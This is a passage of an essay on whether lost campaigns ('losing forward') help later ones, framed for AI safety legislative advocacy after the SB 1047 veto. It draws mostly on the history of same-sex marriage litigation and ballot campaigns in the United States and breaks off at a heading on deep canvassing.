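# Losing forward: what failed campaigns build, and when that helps AI safety advocacy

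## What "losing forward" claims and how to test it

"Losing forward" is an American campaigning phrase for fighting a contest one will probably lose in a way that improves the chance of winning a later one. Campaigners of every kind fall back on the idea after a defeat. They say that although they lost the vote, the movement now has trained staff, a list of supporters, new allies and a draft law. People who campaign for laws to reduce the dangers of advanced AI have had reason to use the idea since 2024, when California's governor vetoed the AI safety bill SB 1047. If it is true, some campaigns that will probably lose are still worth running, but if it is mostly consolation, they waste people and money that a small movement cannot spare.

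The lawyer Evan Wolfson explained "losing forward" in a speech to gay and lesbian lawyers on 30 September 2004. He ran Freedom to Marry, a group working for same-sex marriage across the United States. Eleven states were to hold ballot votes on the subject within weeks, and his side lost them all. Wolfson said in *Marriage Equality and Some Lessons for the Scary Work of Winning* that even where campaigners could not win, they could fight in a way that left them in "a better place for the inevitable next battle." A losing campaign could enlist supporters, build wider coalitions, and give politicians and other public figures enough cover to change their position. In Georgia, for example, it might make some districts safe for African-American leaders to speak up, even if the campaign could not win the state as a whole.

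Wolfson paired this lesson with another, that "wins trump losses." Massachusetts had begun marrying same-sex couples that year, and he thought nothing would move undecided people more than seeing real families helped and nobody hurt. Campaigners in the losing states were to help change the national climate, then benefit when that change reached their own states. So his version of losing forward depends on somebody winning somewhere else.

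Wolfson also bluntly called most of the campaigns then under way "too little, too late." They had started without enough time to persuade anyone, and many avoided talking about actual couples on the advice of pollsters. Campaigns like that, he said, end up "not even losing forward." Just before the election, the magazine *The Advocate* printed half of the speech as *Marriage equality: Losing forward*. Its editors summarized him as arguing that the discussion around the ballot measures would bring equality closer even if every one of them passed. The summary left out his condition that the campaigns be fought well, which he thought few were that year.

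Wolfson's own example of success was California, where voters approved a measure against same-sex marriage in 2000. Polls afterwards showed support for marriage rising, the legislature passed a broad partnership law the next year, and a fuller one was due to take effect in January 2005. This sequence is weak evidence that the losing campaign produced the gains. Wolfson's fourth lesson in the same speech was that younger Americans overwhelmingly agreed with him and would in time replace their elders, which would have raised support in the polls with or without a campaign. He also thought California might have marriage itself by 2005. The courts allowed it in 2008, and voters banned it again within months.

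### What a lost campaign can leave behind

Capacity is whatever a campaign can use again. It comes in roughly five kinds: people; lists and money; relationships; expertise and methods; and precedents and draft law. Some of these last longer than others.

People are the most obvious thing a failed campaign can leave behind. Jay Inslee, then governor of Washington, ran for the 2020 Democratic presidential nomination on climate policy and lost. Former members of his staff formed the core of a new group, Evergreen Action, and Waldman (2021) reported in *From defeat to the White House for young climate advisers* that by April 2021 they were shaping President Biden's climate plans. The group gave them a place to continue their work quite soon after the defeat. Staff without such a place will take other jobs, and volunteers leave sooner than staff.

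A losing campaign has usually spent most of its money by the vote, but other people can still use its donor list. In 1965 the conservative fundraiser Richard Viguerie went to the House of Representatives, which held a record of everyone who had given more than $50 to Barry Goldwater's losing presidential campaign the year before, and copied out 12,500 names by hand. ConservativeHQ's *The World of Richard Viguerie at 90*, a tribute on Viguerie's own site, credits those names as the start of mailing lists that later ran to tens of millions. But donors move house and lose interest, and a list that nobody writes to for five years is worth little.

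Wolfson hoped that a campaign in Michigan too weak to win might still build relationships by bringing in a prominent union or business leader. Someone who has taken a side in public once can do it again more easily. The relationship ends if that person leaves office, and it may do harm if the ally suffers so much for speaking out that others keep quiet.

Expertise is harder to see. Wolfson concluded from what went wrong in 2004 that campaigns should start earlier and talk about couples first and discrimination second, and anyone who heard him could apply this in 2005. Such knowledge is lost when the people who hold it leave without writing it down, and it goes out of date when opponents change their advertising.

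Draft law is the easiest kind of asset to keep. When Inslee left the race, he released his 218-page climate plan for anyone to use. His former staff turned it into their own program, and their group, Evergreen Action, credits that work with shaping core parts of the Inflation Reduction Act, the large US climate law of 2022. This is the group's estimate of its own influence, and other people were also writing climate plans in those years. Drafts also become outdated as the problem changes. Court precedents carry a worse risk, because the other side can use a lost case. In *Make Change, Not Lawsuits* (2009), a guide for same-sex couples, the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and allied groups blame early defeats in Arizona and Indiana for later ones in New York, Washington and Maryland, where judges borrowed the earlier rulings' reasoning.

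### Strategy and leadership

An inventory like this leaves out judgment, and two scholars of organizing give reasons to think that judgment and leadership matter more than the resources it lists. In *Why David Sometimes Wins*, Marshall Ganz (2009) asked why a small, poor association of California farm workers succeeded in the 1960s where the AFL-CIO, the main American union federation, and the Teamsters, then the country's largest union, both failed. He compared the choices the three organizations made at the same moments between 1959 and 1967. He credited the association's strategic capacity, or ability to devise good strategy, which he breaks into how motivated the leaders are, how much relevant knowledge they can reach, and how well they learn from what they try. Leaders who came from the fields and also knew churches, students and unions could think of a consumer boycott and a 300-mile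 pilgrimage. Their richer rivals had mostly union contacts and ran strikes much like those of the past.

Ganz's history is evidence against the idea that defeats automatically build on one another. Organizers tried to unionize California's farm workers in three waves between 1901 and 1951. They often won short-term gains for particular groups, but each wave failed before it could establish a union. When the breakthrough came in 1966, those earlier drives had left no farm workers' union to inherit. Ganz also argues that an organization's strategic capacity can shrink while its resources grow, for instance when its leaders become too alike or answer less to their members, and that nobody may notice until a new challenge arrives. A group could therefore come out of a defeat with more money and a longer list of supporters but be worse at choosing its next fight. Ganz offers this as a framework,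 not as a test of any single factor, and he had been an organizer for the union whose success he explains.

To learn what keeps volunteers active, the political scientist Hahrie Han compared local chapters of two national organizations, one in health and one in environmental politics, for her 2014 book *How Organizations Develop Activists*. She paired chapters that worked on the same issue in similar communities but differed in how well they got people involved. In an interview with Good Authority, she sorted the chapters' methods into three types. Lone wolves rely on information, such as legal briefs and public comments. Mobilizers get as many people as possible to do something easy. Organizers also recruit people, but then invest in making them more capable and committed.

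In *Organizing for Leadership* (Scholars Strategy Network, 2021), Han compares how two environmental groups got supporters to write letters to newspapers. One gave them a template, so they only had to fill in a name and click on a local paper. The other paired each volunteer with someone else in the community and had the two write a letter together. The template yields more letters, but pairing introduces two people who may turn up again, and Han finds that people stay in activism more out of commitment to one another than to the issue. The most active chapters did both, using mobilizing to find people and organizing to keep them.

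Han measured how much activism chapters generated and sustained, but did not study what happens to it after a defeat. Still, her findings suggest checking whether a failed campaign left behind people who can run the next one, as organizing does, or only a list of names, as mobilizing alone does. Organizing may also leave behind people who did not hold the cause's views when they arrived. Han cites the sociologist Ziad Munson, who found that almost half of the front-line activists he studied in the American anti-abortion movement had supported abortion rights, or had no opinion, when they first joined.

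### Four questions for any defeat

To judge whether a particular defeat helped, one needs to know four things.

1. What did the losing campaign leave behind? Only what the campaign added counts. A group that had 50,000 names before it started cannot credit the defeat with them.
2. Who used it later? There should be a person, a list or a text that one can follow from the lost campaign into the later one. Viguerie's handwritten names pass this test, although the beneficiary was a man starting his own firm and not the Goldwater campaign.
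3. What did the opponents gain? Campaigns provoke countermobilization, which is organizing, fundraising and lawmaking on the other side. The effect can run either way. The law professor Ben Depoorter, in *The Upside of Losing*, an essay of 2013, points out that a big victory can lull the winners into a false sense of security while it stirs up the losers.
4. What would have happened otherwise? This is the counterfactual, and it includes whatever else the same people could have done with the same money.

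The fourth is the hardest. Many people believe that opponents of abortion won by losing *Roe v. Wade*, the 1973 Supreme Court decision that protected abortion rights, because the loss gave them something to rally against for decades. The law professor Michael Dorf (2014), in *When Do Rights Activists Win By Losing And When Do They Lose By Losing?*, thinks there is some truth in this, but notes that evaluating it would require knowing what would have happened had the Court ruled the other way. Since nobody knows that, the best available substitute is a comparison with similar places or movements that did not fight, or that fought and made no progress.

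The usual stories lack that comparison. Studying only the defeats that came before a victory creates a bias called selection on success. The political scientist Barbara Geddes (1990), in *How the Cases You Choose Affect the Answers You Get*, showed how badly this kind of bias can mislead. Scholars had looked at a few fast-growing economies, most often Taiwan, South Korea, Singapore, Brazil and Mexico, seen that all of them tightly controlled labor unions, and concluded that controlling labor helps growth. Geddes scored developing countries on labor repression, from 1 for free unions and legal strikes to 4 for banned or wholly controlled unions or severe violence against workers, and compared the scores with growth in output per person from 1960 to 1982. Within East Asia, repression accounted for 56 percent of the variation in growth (r² = 0.56). Across the developing world, slow-growing countries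 had repressed their workers just as often as fast-growing ones, and repression accounted for 7 percent of the variation, with a slightly negative slope.

Wolfson's speech has the same weakness. He took heart from four earlier American struggles over marriage (divorce, interracial marriage, contraception and the legal subordination of wives), all of which reformers had won. Anyone who reads only about movements that won will find stubborn leaders and instructive defeats in each, but cannot tell whether the movements that disappeared had those too. Ganz and Han did better by comparing successes with failures or weaker performers. For lost campaigns, the proper comparison group is every campaign that lost, including those whose members went home and left few records, like much of the Knights of Labor, a major American labor organization of the 1880s. Nobody has a complete list of these campaigns.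 A few well-documented histories can show how a defeat helped or hurt, but not how often defeats do either.

### Three claims under one name

People who talk about losing forward may mean that defeat has some benefits, that it does more good than harm, or that one should start a campaign expecting to lose. People often treat evidence for one of these claims as evidence for another.

The claim that defeat has some benefits is weak because it is nearly always true. After the Supreme Court upheld a state law against gay sex in *Bowers v. Hardwick* in 1986, activists founded at least 21 state organizations before the Court reversed itself in 2003, according to the law professor Douglas NeJaime in *Winning Through Losing* (Balkinization, 2011). NeJaime was arguing against scholars who treated a loss in court as simply bad for a movement, and the new groups are a reasonable counterexample to that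 view. He did not claim to know when such gains outweigh the damage, and he left that question to future work.

Judging whether a loss did more good than harm requires counting all of its effects. Dorf suspects that *Bowers* delayed the recognition of gay rights and made even the later victories more timid, though he admits he cannot be confident. The same loss could have left the movement with many more organizations and also delayed recognition by several years.

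Starting a campaign in the expectation of losing needs an even stronger argument, because the campaigner could have waited or done something else. Depoorter argues that losing a lawsuit can help a cause. A sympathetic plaintiff who loses can show the public how harsh the law is, and a court that says it has no power to help shifts the pressure onto legislators. But he also warns of the harm a bad precedent does, and of a conflict of interest, since the organization behind a lawsuit may gain from a defeat that the plaintiff suffers from. Some lawyers do work this way. Jules Lobel, who brought cases with the Center for Constitutional Rights to spur social movements, told Democracy Now! in *Success Without Victory* (2003) that he had lost about 10 or 15 of them. He had also recently won a case against a maximum-security prison in Ohio that no one else would take because it looked hopeless, so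 expectations of defeat are not always reliable either.

Wolfson's speech gives little support to this last claim. In 2004 his opponents had put the measures on the ballot, and his side could choose only how to fight them. His organization, Freedom to Marry, advised restraint when it could choose whether to fight. It was one of nine groups that warned couples against ill-timed lawsuits in the ACLU's *LGBT Organizations Point Out that Lawsuits Could Set Back Progress on Marriage*. The groups flatly rejected the idea that couples who cannot marry anyway are no worse off for losing a few cases. They argued that a court that has ruled against marriage must later overrule itself, which usually takes longer than waiting would have. A loss also influences judges elsewhere and weakens the same constitutional arguments in disputes over jobs, adoption and child custody. They pointed to the 17 years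 it took to undo *Bowers*, during which many gay Americans lost jobs or custody of their children because others read the ruling as permission to discriminate.

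## Same-sex marriage in the US courts, 1971 to 2003

The lawyers who warned couples against ill-timed lawsuits had decades of cases to learn from. Couples lost the first cases. They later won in court in Hawaii, but voters undid the victory before anyone could marry. They finally won the right to marry in Massachusetts in 2003.

### Baker v. Nelson

Richard Baker and James Michael McConnell sued after a Minnesota county clerk refused them a marriage license. They relied partly on *Loving v. Virginia*, the 1967 case in which the US Supreme Court struck down bans on interracial marriage. The Minnesota Supreme Court ruled against them in 1971 because it thought a restriction based on sex was different from one based on race. A year later the US Supreme Court dismissed their appeal in one sentence, saying it raised no substantial federal question.

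At that time the Court had to take this kind of appeal, so a dismissal counted as a ruling on the merits and bound lower courts, even without an explanation. In November 2014 the federal appeals court for Michigan, Ohio, Kentucky and Tennessee relied on *Baker* when it upheld those states' bans on same-sex marriage. Four other appeals courts had decided earlier that year that *Baker* was no longer binding because of newer rulings. But judges could still rely on it to rule against couples until June 2015, when the Supreme Court overruled it in *Obergefell v. Hodges* and required every state to let same-sex couples marry.

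The early couples gained little from this. According to Freedom to Marry's own history of the campaign, courts in Washington and Kentucky rejected similar cases, and several states, beginning with Maryland, explicitly banned same-sex marriage. The next wave of lawsuits came nearly twenty years after the first. The history traces the later national strategy to a 140-page thesis that Evan Wolfson wrote as a Harvard law student in 1983, rather than to any staff, donors or organization the early couples left behind.

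### From Hawaii to Massachusetts

Several couples began the Hawaii case, *Baehr v. Lewin*, at the start of the 1990s. Their lawyer, Dan Foley, brought in Wolfson, who was then at the gay rights law group Lambda Legal. In 1993 the state's supreme court held that refusing the couples marriage licenses violated the equal protection guarantee in Hawaii's constitution unless the state could show a compelling reason. *Baker* didn't prevent this ruling because it concerned only the federal constitution. The state failed to show such a reason at a trial in 1996, and the trial ruling was put on hold while the state appealed.

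In September 1996, with the trial under way, Congress passed the Defense of Marriage Act by 342 to 67 in the House and 85 to 14 in the Senate. The law denied same-sex couples more than 1,100 federal protections that come with marriage, although no state yet let them marry. That part of the law stood until 2013. By 1998 many state legislatures had passed their own bans, and some had taken away benefits that gay workers already had, such as health coverage and bereavement leave. In November 1998 Hawaii's voters amended their constitution to take the question away from the courts. Wolfson points out in *Where Perry Fits in the National Strategy* that the amendment left the legislature free to allow same-sex marriage later. But the couples had lost what they won at trial.

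Much of the work done for the Hawaii case was still useful elsewhere. During the case, Wolfson got national gay rights groups to meet regularly and unite behind a statement called the Marriage Resolution. He toured the country asking people to endorse it, and small local groups formed, including in Massachusetts and New York. Mary Bonauto of the legal organization Gay & Lesbian Advocates & Defenders (GLAD) then brought a case in Vermont with two local lawyers, Beth Robinson and Susan Murray. They again relied on the state constitution. In 1999 Vermont's supreme court ruled that the state owed same-sex couples the benefits of marriage but let the legislature decide how to provide them. The legislature created civil unions. Opponents organized under the slogan "Take Back Vermont" and unseated sixteen lawmakers who had voted for civil unions.

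Bonauto and GLAD sued in Massachusetts in 2001. A local group, the Massachusetts Freedom to Marry Coalition, talked to legislators and congregations while the case went through the courts. On 18 November 2003 the state's highest court ruled for the couples in *Goodridge v. Department of Public Health*. Supporters remembered Hawaii and expected an attempt to amend the constitution, so they formed a coalition, MassEquality, to lobby legislators and help re-elect friendly ones. They also had more time, since two successive legislatures must approve an amendment in Massachusetts before it goes to voters.

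Freedom to Marry was describing its own success, but outside scholars also give Wolfson a large role. *Legal entrepreneurship and the evolution of multidimensional advocacy in social movements* (Bailey, Collins and colleagues, 2024) combines a case study of Wolfson's career with an analysis of articles in *The Advocate* from 1989 to 2008. It concludes that Wolfson connected gay rights groups, funders and outside allies, especially after 2001. It also finds that this work favored couples who wanted to marry over gay people with other needs or more radical aims.

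Most of these assets, including the meetings, the Marriage Resolution and the Vermont lawsuit, came before the 1998 vote, while the Hawaii couples were winning. The defeat did teach campaigners that they had to defend a court victory politically, and it was one of Wolfson's reasons for starting a national organization, Freedom to Marry. The Evelyn & Walter Haas Jr. Fund seeded it with a $2.5 million challenge grant, offered in 2001. Hawaii shows that a failed campaign can pass on capacity, but it is weaker evidence that the failure created that capacity.

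### How advocates use a loss

In *Winning Through Losing*, NeJaime argues that advocates can use a loss in court to their advantage. Once a court has refused to help, they can tell legislators and voters that nobody else will fix the problem. NeJaime was responding to a dispute about the value of winning in court. Optimists thought victories rallied supporters and put pressure on officials, while pessimists thought courts could deliver little change and distracted movements from better tactics. Both sides generally assumed that losing was bad for a movement. NeJaime agreed with the pessimists that courts are limited, but argued that advocates could make use of those limits.

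He separated what a loss does inside a movement from how advocates use it outside. Inside, it may anger members, strengthen their resolve, bring in donations and give an organization a clearer identity. Outside, advocates cite the loss to argue that another venue, such as a legislature, a state court or a ballot, must act. This is harder because it depends on persuading people who do not belong to the movement.

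NeJaime's best example is *Bowers v. Hardwick*. Between that ruling and its reversal, eleven states ended their bans on gay sex, eight of them through their own courts. In his summary for the law blog Balkinization, NeJaime credits this state work with helping to bring about the reversal. But in 1987, a year after *Bowers*, the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., reasoned that if states could criminalize the conduct that defined gay people, a lower court could hardly object to other official discrimination against them.

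NeJaime argued in his original article only that a loss may help, and he complains in *Before Losing* (2025) that some readers took him to mean that suing helps whether one wins or loses. In a 2011 response, the legal scholar Catherine Albiston pointed out that his argument depended on words like "may" and "might." She expected losses to be most useful when one faction controls the courts and an opposing faction controls the legislature, since a movement that loses in one can turn to the other. If one party controls every branch, a loss can settle the law against the movement for years. Albiston also warned that a defeat can make a cause look undeserving, and that advocates do not control how the public understands it.

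NeJaime applies these conditions to *United States v. Skrmetti*, in which the ACLU and its allies challenged Tennessee's ban on gender-affirming medical care for minors. Most observers expected them to lose, and in 2025 they did, six to three. Tennessee's leaders and the federal attorney general praised the ruling, so there was almost no official left who might reverse it. A federal appeals court soon cited the ruling to uphold a Georgia county's refusal to insure transition surgery. A three-judge panel of the same court had earlier found that refusal discriminatory, with one judge dissenting.

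He says that lawyers should work out beforehand what a loss would permit, who could reverse it and how the public would interpret it, but he does not judge whether the ACLU should have sued. Lawyers can also limit the damage from a loss by choosing where to sue. A state court's ruling on its state's constitution directly affects only that state, while the Supreme Court's reading of the federal constitution affects all of them. The marriage lawyers in Hawaii, Vermont and Massachusetts had limited their risk this way.

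### Suing in the expectation of defeat

A movement that takes NeJaime's advice would rarely want to lose. Depoorter thinks some cases are worth bringing even at the risk of losing, and his main example is *Kelo v. City of New London*. In 2005 the Supreme Court let a Connecticut city take people's homes for a private redevelopment. The Institute for Justice, a libertarian law firm that represented the owners, had hoped to win but knew that a loss would help it politically. The justices wrote that states could still set stricter rules, and within five years 43 states had changed their laws. Depoorter acknowledges that the firm might still have preferred to win in court, and cites the law professor Ilya Somin's argument that many of the new laws protect owners only weakly.

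In Depoorter's account, a group deciding whether to sue should weigh the publicity it would gain from a loss against the harm from a bad precedent. The harm is smallest when precedent is already against the group, as it was in *Kelo*, because another loss changes little. But if the law is too settled, a court may dismiss the case as frivolous, or the higher courts may refuse to hear it. The publicity helps most when ordinary people can imagine being in the plaintiff's place.

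*Baker* was a poor case to lose by both measures. The loss set the Supreme Court's first precedent on same-sex marriage, and few Americans in 1972 would have sympathized with the couple.

Jules Lobel, the lawyer with the long record of lost cases, worries less about precedent and sees a courtroom partly as a place to protest. In his Democracy Now! interview, he began with the lawyers who challenged the fugitive slave laws before the Civil War. They lost repeatedly but mobilized Northern opinion against the laws, and Lobel says the arguments in Salmon Chase's briefs became central to the platform of the new Republican Party. This is a good example because one can trace both Chase and his arguments from the lost cases to a party that won.

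Lobel's other examples are weaker. Steelworkers sued to stop U.S. Steel from closing its plants in Youngstown, Ohio, and lost. Lobel credits them with inspiring resistance elsewhere, but he also says that steel jobs in the valleys around Pittsburgh fell from 55,000 to fewer than 5,000. He said of a pending case about prisoners at Guantánamo Bay that his side would have achieved its purposes whether it won or lost. If any result counts as success, we can't tell which lawsuits were a waste. Dorf has some sympathy for making one's case and accepting the result, but he finally calls it irresponsible because a movement could spend the same money on lobbying or public education.

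### The objection that lawsuits helped the opponents

The political scientist Gerald Rosenberg thought the marriage lawsuits had been a disaster. *Courting Disaster* (Rosenberg, 2005) argued that campaigners had not built a movement that could persuade their fellow citizens, so each court victory provoked opponents they were too weak to resist. Rosenberg pointed to the Hawaii amendment, the Defense of Marriage Act and the state bans that followed, which had reached at least 39 states by the 2004 election. In this view, the movement would have done better if it had lost its lawsuits or never brought them.

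That last remark shows that Rosenberg's evidence does little to undermine the case for losing forward. Rosenberg and the legal historian Michael Klarman, who also blamed the litigation for a backlash, were mainly criticizing victories that came too early. When a court rules against a movement, the movement's opponents have less reason to be alarmed. But lawyers cannot count on losing, and the threat of a victory was enough to provoke Congress in 1996. Opponents may therefore mobilize against a lawsuit long before anyone knows whether it will fail.

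Rosenberg also believed that lawsuits used up effort that should have gone into politics. When lawyers told him that litigation was only one of their tactics, he asked what share of their budgets went to the others, and says they admitted it was not much. This is an anecdote, and later research mostly contradicts it for marriage. Bailey and colleagues report fairly strong agreement among scholars that the movement's lawyers combined lawsuits with lobbying, public education and organizing. Leachman (2014) examined more than two decades of the movement's history and found that litigation drew more news coverage than other tactics, and that groups which litigated were more likely to survive. But stronger groups may have been better able to afford lawsuits, and a group can survive without having spent its money in the best way.

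The law professor Jane Schacter, discussing the paper with Rosenberg, doubted that staying out of court would have prevented the opposition. She expected people who felt strongly about abortion or marriage to organize as soon as they saw the law changing against them, whichever institution changed it. Rosenberg suspected that Americans resent judges more than legislators they can vote out, but admitted that this needed testing. Wolfson rejects the word "backlash" because the hostility predated the lawsuits. Dorf and Tarrow interviewed ten leading gay rights activists for *Strange Bedfellows* to explore whether opponents who organized in advance had drawn the movement into the marriage fight.

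The movement's main organizations could not have kept marriage out of court anyway. NeJaime notes in *The Legal Mobilization Dilemma* that one person can sue and bind the rest of the group, which is harder to do in a legislature. In Hawaii, Foley was already representing the couples when he brought in Wolfson. Price and Keck (2015) use disputes over abortion and the right to die in *Movement Litigation and Unilateral Disarmament* to argue that judges often stay just as active when a movement's lawyers decide not to sue. So the realistic alternative to the lawsuits Rosenberg criticized may have been similar lawsuits with less experienced lawyers.

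The timing of the Hawaii case shows that it set off hostile laws. Congress passed the Defense of Marriage Act during the trial, and it is hard to see why it would have acted that year otherwise. But the case cannot settle this dispute, because nobody can observe what would have happened without it. The same laws might have come later anyway, and a campaign through legislatures might have met just as much resistance.

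We also can't tell from the Hawaii case how much sooner Massachusetts acted because of it. Same-sex couples could marry in the Netherlands from 2001 and in Ontario from 2003, before Massachusetts acted. Wolfson says the Hawaii case encouraged campaigners in those countries too, but he was one of its lawyers. Klarman came to see same-sex marriage as inevitable, and The American Prospect's reviewer, who was less worried about backlash than Klarman, found that argument convincing. If Klarman is right, the hostile laws delayed same-sex marriage but could not prevent it, and the earlier lawsuits could at most have brought it sooner.

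## Same-sex marriage at the ballot box, 2004 to 2012

Massachusetts began marrying same-sex couples in May 2004. Opponents in other states used ballot measures to write bans into their constitutions, so that state judges could not allow same-sex marriage there. For eight years they won almost every vote. Then, on one day in November 2012, supporters of same-sex marriage won four statewide votes. One was in Maine, where they had lost in 2009. Maine is a useful test of losing forward because it voted twice on much the same question, and some volunteers worked on both campaigns.

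### The defeats

Thirteen states amended their constitutions to ban same-sex marriage in 2004. Missouri and Louisiana voted in late summer, and the other eleven voted in November. The Initiative & Referendum Institute's *2004 Election Summary* (2004) lists all eleven November measures as passing. Nine of the thirteen amendments also ruled out civil unions or anything else resembling marriage.

| State | Vote for the ban (%) | Also barred civil unions |
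|---|---|---|
| Mississippi | 86 | No |
| Louisiana | 78 | Yes |
| Georgia | 76 | Yes |
| Oklahoma | 76 | Yes |
| Arkansas | 75 | Yes |
| Kentucky | 75 | Yes |
| North Dakota | 73 | Yes |
| Missouri | 71 | No |
| Montana | 67 | No |
| Utah | 66 | Yes |
| Ohio | 62 | Yes |
| Michigan | 59 | Yes |
| Oregon | 57 | No |

Gay rights groups had put much of their money into Oregon, where they thought they had their best chance. Windy City Times reported that they raised about $2.8 million and outspent the other side, but they still lost by 14 points.

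The defeat in California hurt more because same-sex couples there were already marrying. The state's supreme court had ruled for them in May 2008, and in November voters reversed the ruling by passing Proposition 8. The certified result was 52.24 percent to 47.76 percent, according to Ballotpedia's *California Proposition 8, Same-Sex Marriage Ban Initiative (2008)*. Early polls had shown little support for the measure, so its opponents were slow to raise money. They eventually collected more than $40 million, but Evan Wolfson says that $28 million came in the last few weeks, too late to do much good.

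Maine's legislature passed a same-sex marriage law in the spring of 2009, and the governor signed it. Opponents gathered signatures for a repeal vote before the law took effect, and that November voters repealed it by 52.9 percent to 47.1, according to Ballotpedia's *Maine Question 1, Same-Sex Marriage Referendum (2009)*. Windy City Times (2009) called it the 31st statewide loss for same-sex marriage, with no wins. That count left out Arizona, where voters in 2006 narrowly rejected a ban that also covered civil unions. Two years later, Arizona passed a ban that covered only same-sex marriage, with 56 percent of the vote.

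### A plan for the whole country

After the ballot losses of November 2004, some leading gay rights groups wanted to retreat from marriage, and state campaigners found it harder to raise money from their usual backers. *Philanthropy's Role in The Fight for Marriage Equality* (Soskis 2018), a history written for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, describes how the losses led a few wealthy gay donors to increase their support. Tim Gill, who had made a fortune in publishing software, started a political fund alongside his foundation. He and other funders pressed the rival organizations to agree on a strategy.

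In May 2005 ten of the movement's leaders, most of them lawyers, met for two days in an airport hotel in Jersey City. They adopted a paper called *Winning Marriage*, written mainly by Matt Coles of the ACLU. As Hunter explains in *Varieties of Constitutional Experience* (2017), Coles and his colleagues thought that the Supreme Court and Congress usually confirm a change that much of the country has already accepted. They therefore wanted to win ten states with full marriage, ten with civil unions, ten with some lesser protection and, in the remaining twenty, more favorable public opinion. They expected this to take fifteen to twenty years, after which it might be safe to ask the Supreme Court for the rest. They proposed to run the effort like a national election campaign, with a central organization, constant polling, a focus on the undecided "movable middle" and a smaller role for lawsuits.

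Every major gay rights group signed on. Soskis doubts they would have agreed so formally without pressure from the funders, who were reacting partly to the 2004 defeats. But a group of foundations had begun pooling their marriage grants in March 2004, eight months before the votes, and in 2001 Wolfson had called for a long national campaign. The defeats made people willing to act together on ideas they already had.

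The plan failed its first big test at the polls, Proposition 8. The strategists met again in March 2010 and decided to work even harder to persuade voters. Freedom to Marry, Wolfson's organization, became the central campaign they had asked for in 2005. At the start of 2010 it had an annual budget of $1.4 million and three new employees, according to Cassels in *Freedom to Marry's Wolfson Reflects on a Year of Victories & Defeats*. It grew from five people to forty, and in 2012 it took in $8.5 million. Donors gave much more after these losses than before, which is unusual, although the 2004 losses had made money harder to raise in the short run.

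### From rights to love

For years campaigners had told voters how many legal rights and benefits came with marriage. In 2003 the ACLU paid for focus groups, and the researchers advised talking about commitment instead. They found that about a third of voters were not consistently for or against same-sex marriage, and thought campaigners should try to reach them.

Later research explained why listing the benefits of marriage had failed to persuade undecided voters. In one survey funded by Gill's foundation, 57 percent of respondents said that gay people did not share their basic values. A January 2008 guide from two advocacy groups described undecided voters as more torn than hostile. They saw marriage as a bond between two people, and thought gay couples could handle the legal side by writing wills. When campaigners listed benefits, these voters concluded that gay couples' reasons for marrying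 were different from their own.

Few campaigns acted on this. The canvassers who fought Proposition 8 worked from a script with a few talking points, one of which began "regardless of how you feel about gay people." A different approach showed promise in Santa Barbara, where campaigners ran a television advertisement called "Garden Wedding" before the vote. Within a week, support for same-sex marriage there had risen by eleven points, while it stayed flat in a comparison county. Santa Barbara later became the only county in Southern California to reject Proposition 8. But this was a single comparison, and the two counties could have differed for reasons other than the advertisement. Wolfson and his allies had wanted to raise $10 million to run such advertisements across the state, but donors would not give it unless a vote or ruling was near.

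After the Maine defeat, Thalia Zepatos of Freedom to Marry and the pollster Lisa Grove went through more than 85 sets of data from past campaigns. Wolfson and Levins Morales's *“Love is Love” and Other Stories*, an interview with Wolfson, describes what they learned. His side had started with slim majorities in both California and Maine, but its opponents won some of those voters over. The people it still had to persuade did not mind gay couples having health coverage, but didn't see why those couples needed marriage. A speech that mixed love with insurance and the Constitution did not convince them. They responded better to messages about love and commitment alone, and to people like themselves, such as the parents of a gay son, describing how they had changed their minds.

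The new message was already seven years old. The losses of 2008 and 2009 mattered because they ended an argument inside the movement. Wolfson recalls that colleagues who half agreed with him still wanted proof, and nobody could provide it without first running the campaign he had in mind. By 2010 the more cautious approach had failed so often that its defenders had few arguments left.

In November 2012 campaigners used the message in four states and won all four. Voters approved same-sex marriage by about 53 percent to 47 in Maine, 52 to 48 in Maryland and 54 to 46 in Washington. In Minnesota they rejected a constitutional ban, also by about 52 to 48. The winning campaigns raised nearly $42 million in total, against about $11 million for the other side. Much of the winners' money arrived early enough to buy advertising time cheaply. When supporters of the Minnesota ban broadcast the advertisement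 that had worked best for their side in California, the campaign against the ban aired its response within a day.

### Going door to door in Maine

Three months after Proposition 8 passed, activists from the Los Angeles Gay and Lesbian Center went back to voters to find out why their side had lost. They began with a short list of questions about how people had voted in November and why. Freedom to Marry's *Persuasion Through Values-Based Conversations* reports 40,000 such conversations in six California communities in the first year. This work led to what organizers now call deep canvassing, a long conversation without a fixed script in which the canvasser mostly listens.

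In Maine, a canvasser began by asking how strongly the voter supported same-sex marriage, usually on a five-point scale. If the voter was firmly for or against, the canvasser went on to the next house. Otherwise the canvasser asked for the voter's main reason, and then why that reason mattered. The canvasser next asked about the voter's own life, such as what being married had meant to them or whether they knew any gay couples, then told a personal story in return and brought the conversation back to real couples who wanted to marry. Trainers hoped the voter would do two-thirds of the talking, and they told canvassers never to dodge an objection by changing the subject.

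A reporter watched one of these conversations in Dexter, a small town where 69 percent had voted against same-sex marriage in 2009. In Michigan Public's *Getting To Yes On Gay Marriage, One Voter At A Time* (2012), Rion Tucker, a 20-year-old canvasser, knocks on the door of a bearded veteran who says he is definitely opposed. Tucker asks whether he has ever been in love. The man says that his fiancée died and that he never wanted to marry anyone else. They talk about his Catholic faith and a lesbian couple he once knew who were raising children. By the end he says he is all for people having the right to love whom they're with, though nobody knows how he voted. He was not on Tucker's list, and under the campaign's usual rule a canvasser would have thanked him and left.

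Maine's 2009 campaign enlisted more than 8,000 volunteers, according to the ACLU of Maine, but its leaders assumed that they could not change anyone's mind, so they had the volunteers find existing supporters and get them to vote. Freedom to Marry says that the planners of the next campaign built their program around conversations in 2011 partly because volunteers from 2009 were eager to try persuasion. One 2009 volunteer wrote about seeing a new office fill with phones and computers for the 2012 campaign, and remembered going to a different office after work three years earlier to make calls and bring food.

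EqualityMaine, the state's main gay rights group, began its outreach after the 2009 vote and in August 2011 started collecting signatures for another vote. It needed 57,277 signatures and got 85,216. Between March 2011 and November 2012, campaigners held 172,096 conversations, at the door or by phone, with about 125,000 people. Roughly 700,000 people voted on the question. Volunteers held a little over a third of the conversations and paid staff held the rest. A conversation at the door took about seven minutes, and a volunteer typically had four per shift, two of them with undecided people.

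This was expensive. The gifts Soskis lists for Maine total about $6 million. The campaign also kept lists of the supporters it had found, and canvassers returned in the final weeks to urge them to vote early. The lists were not entirely reliable. On one outing in 2012, canvassers reached six people, and two who were listed as supporters were opposed. One of them said she had switched to supporting same-sex marriage and then switched back.

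### Does deep canvassing work?

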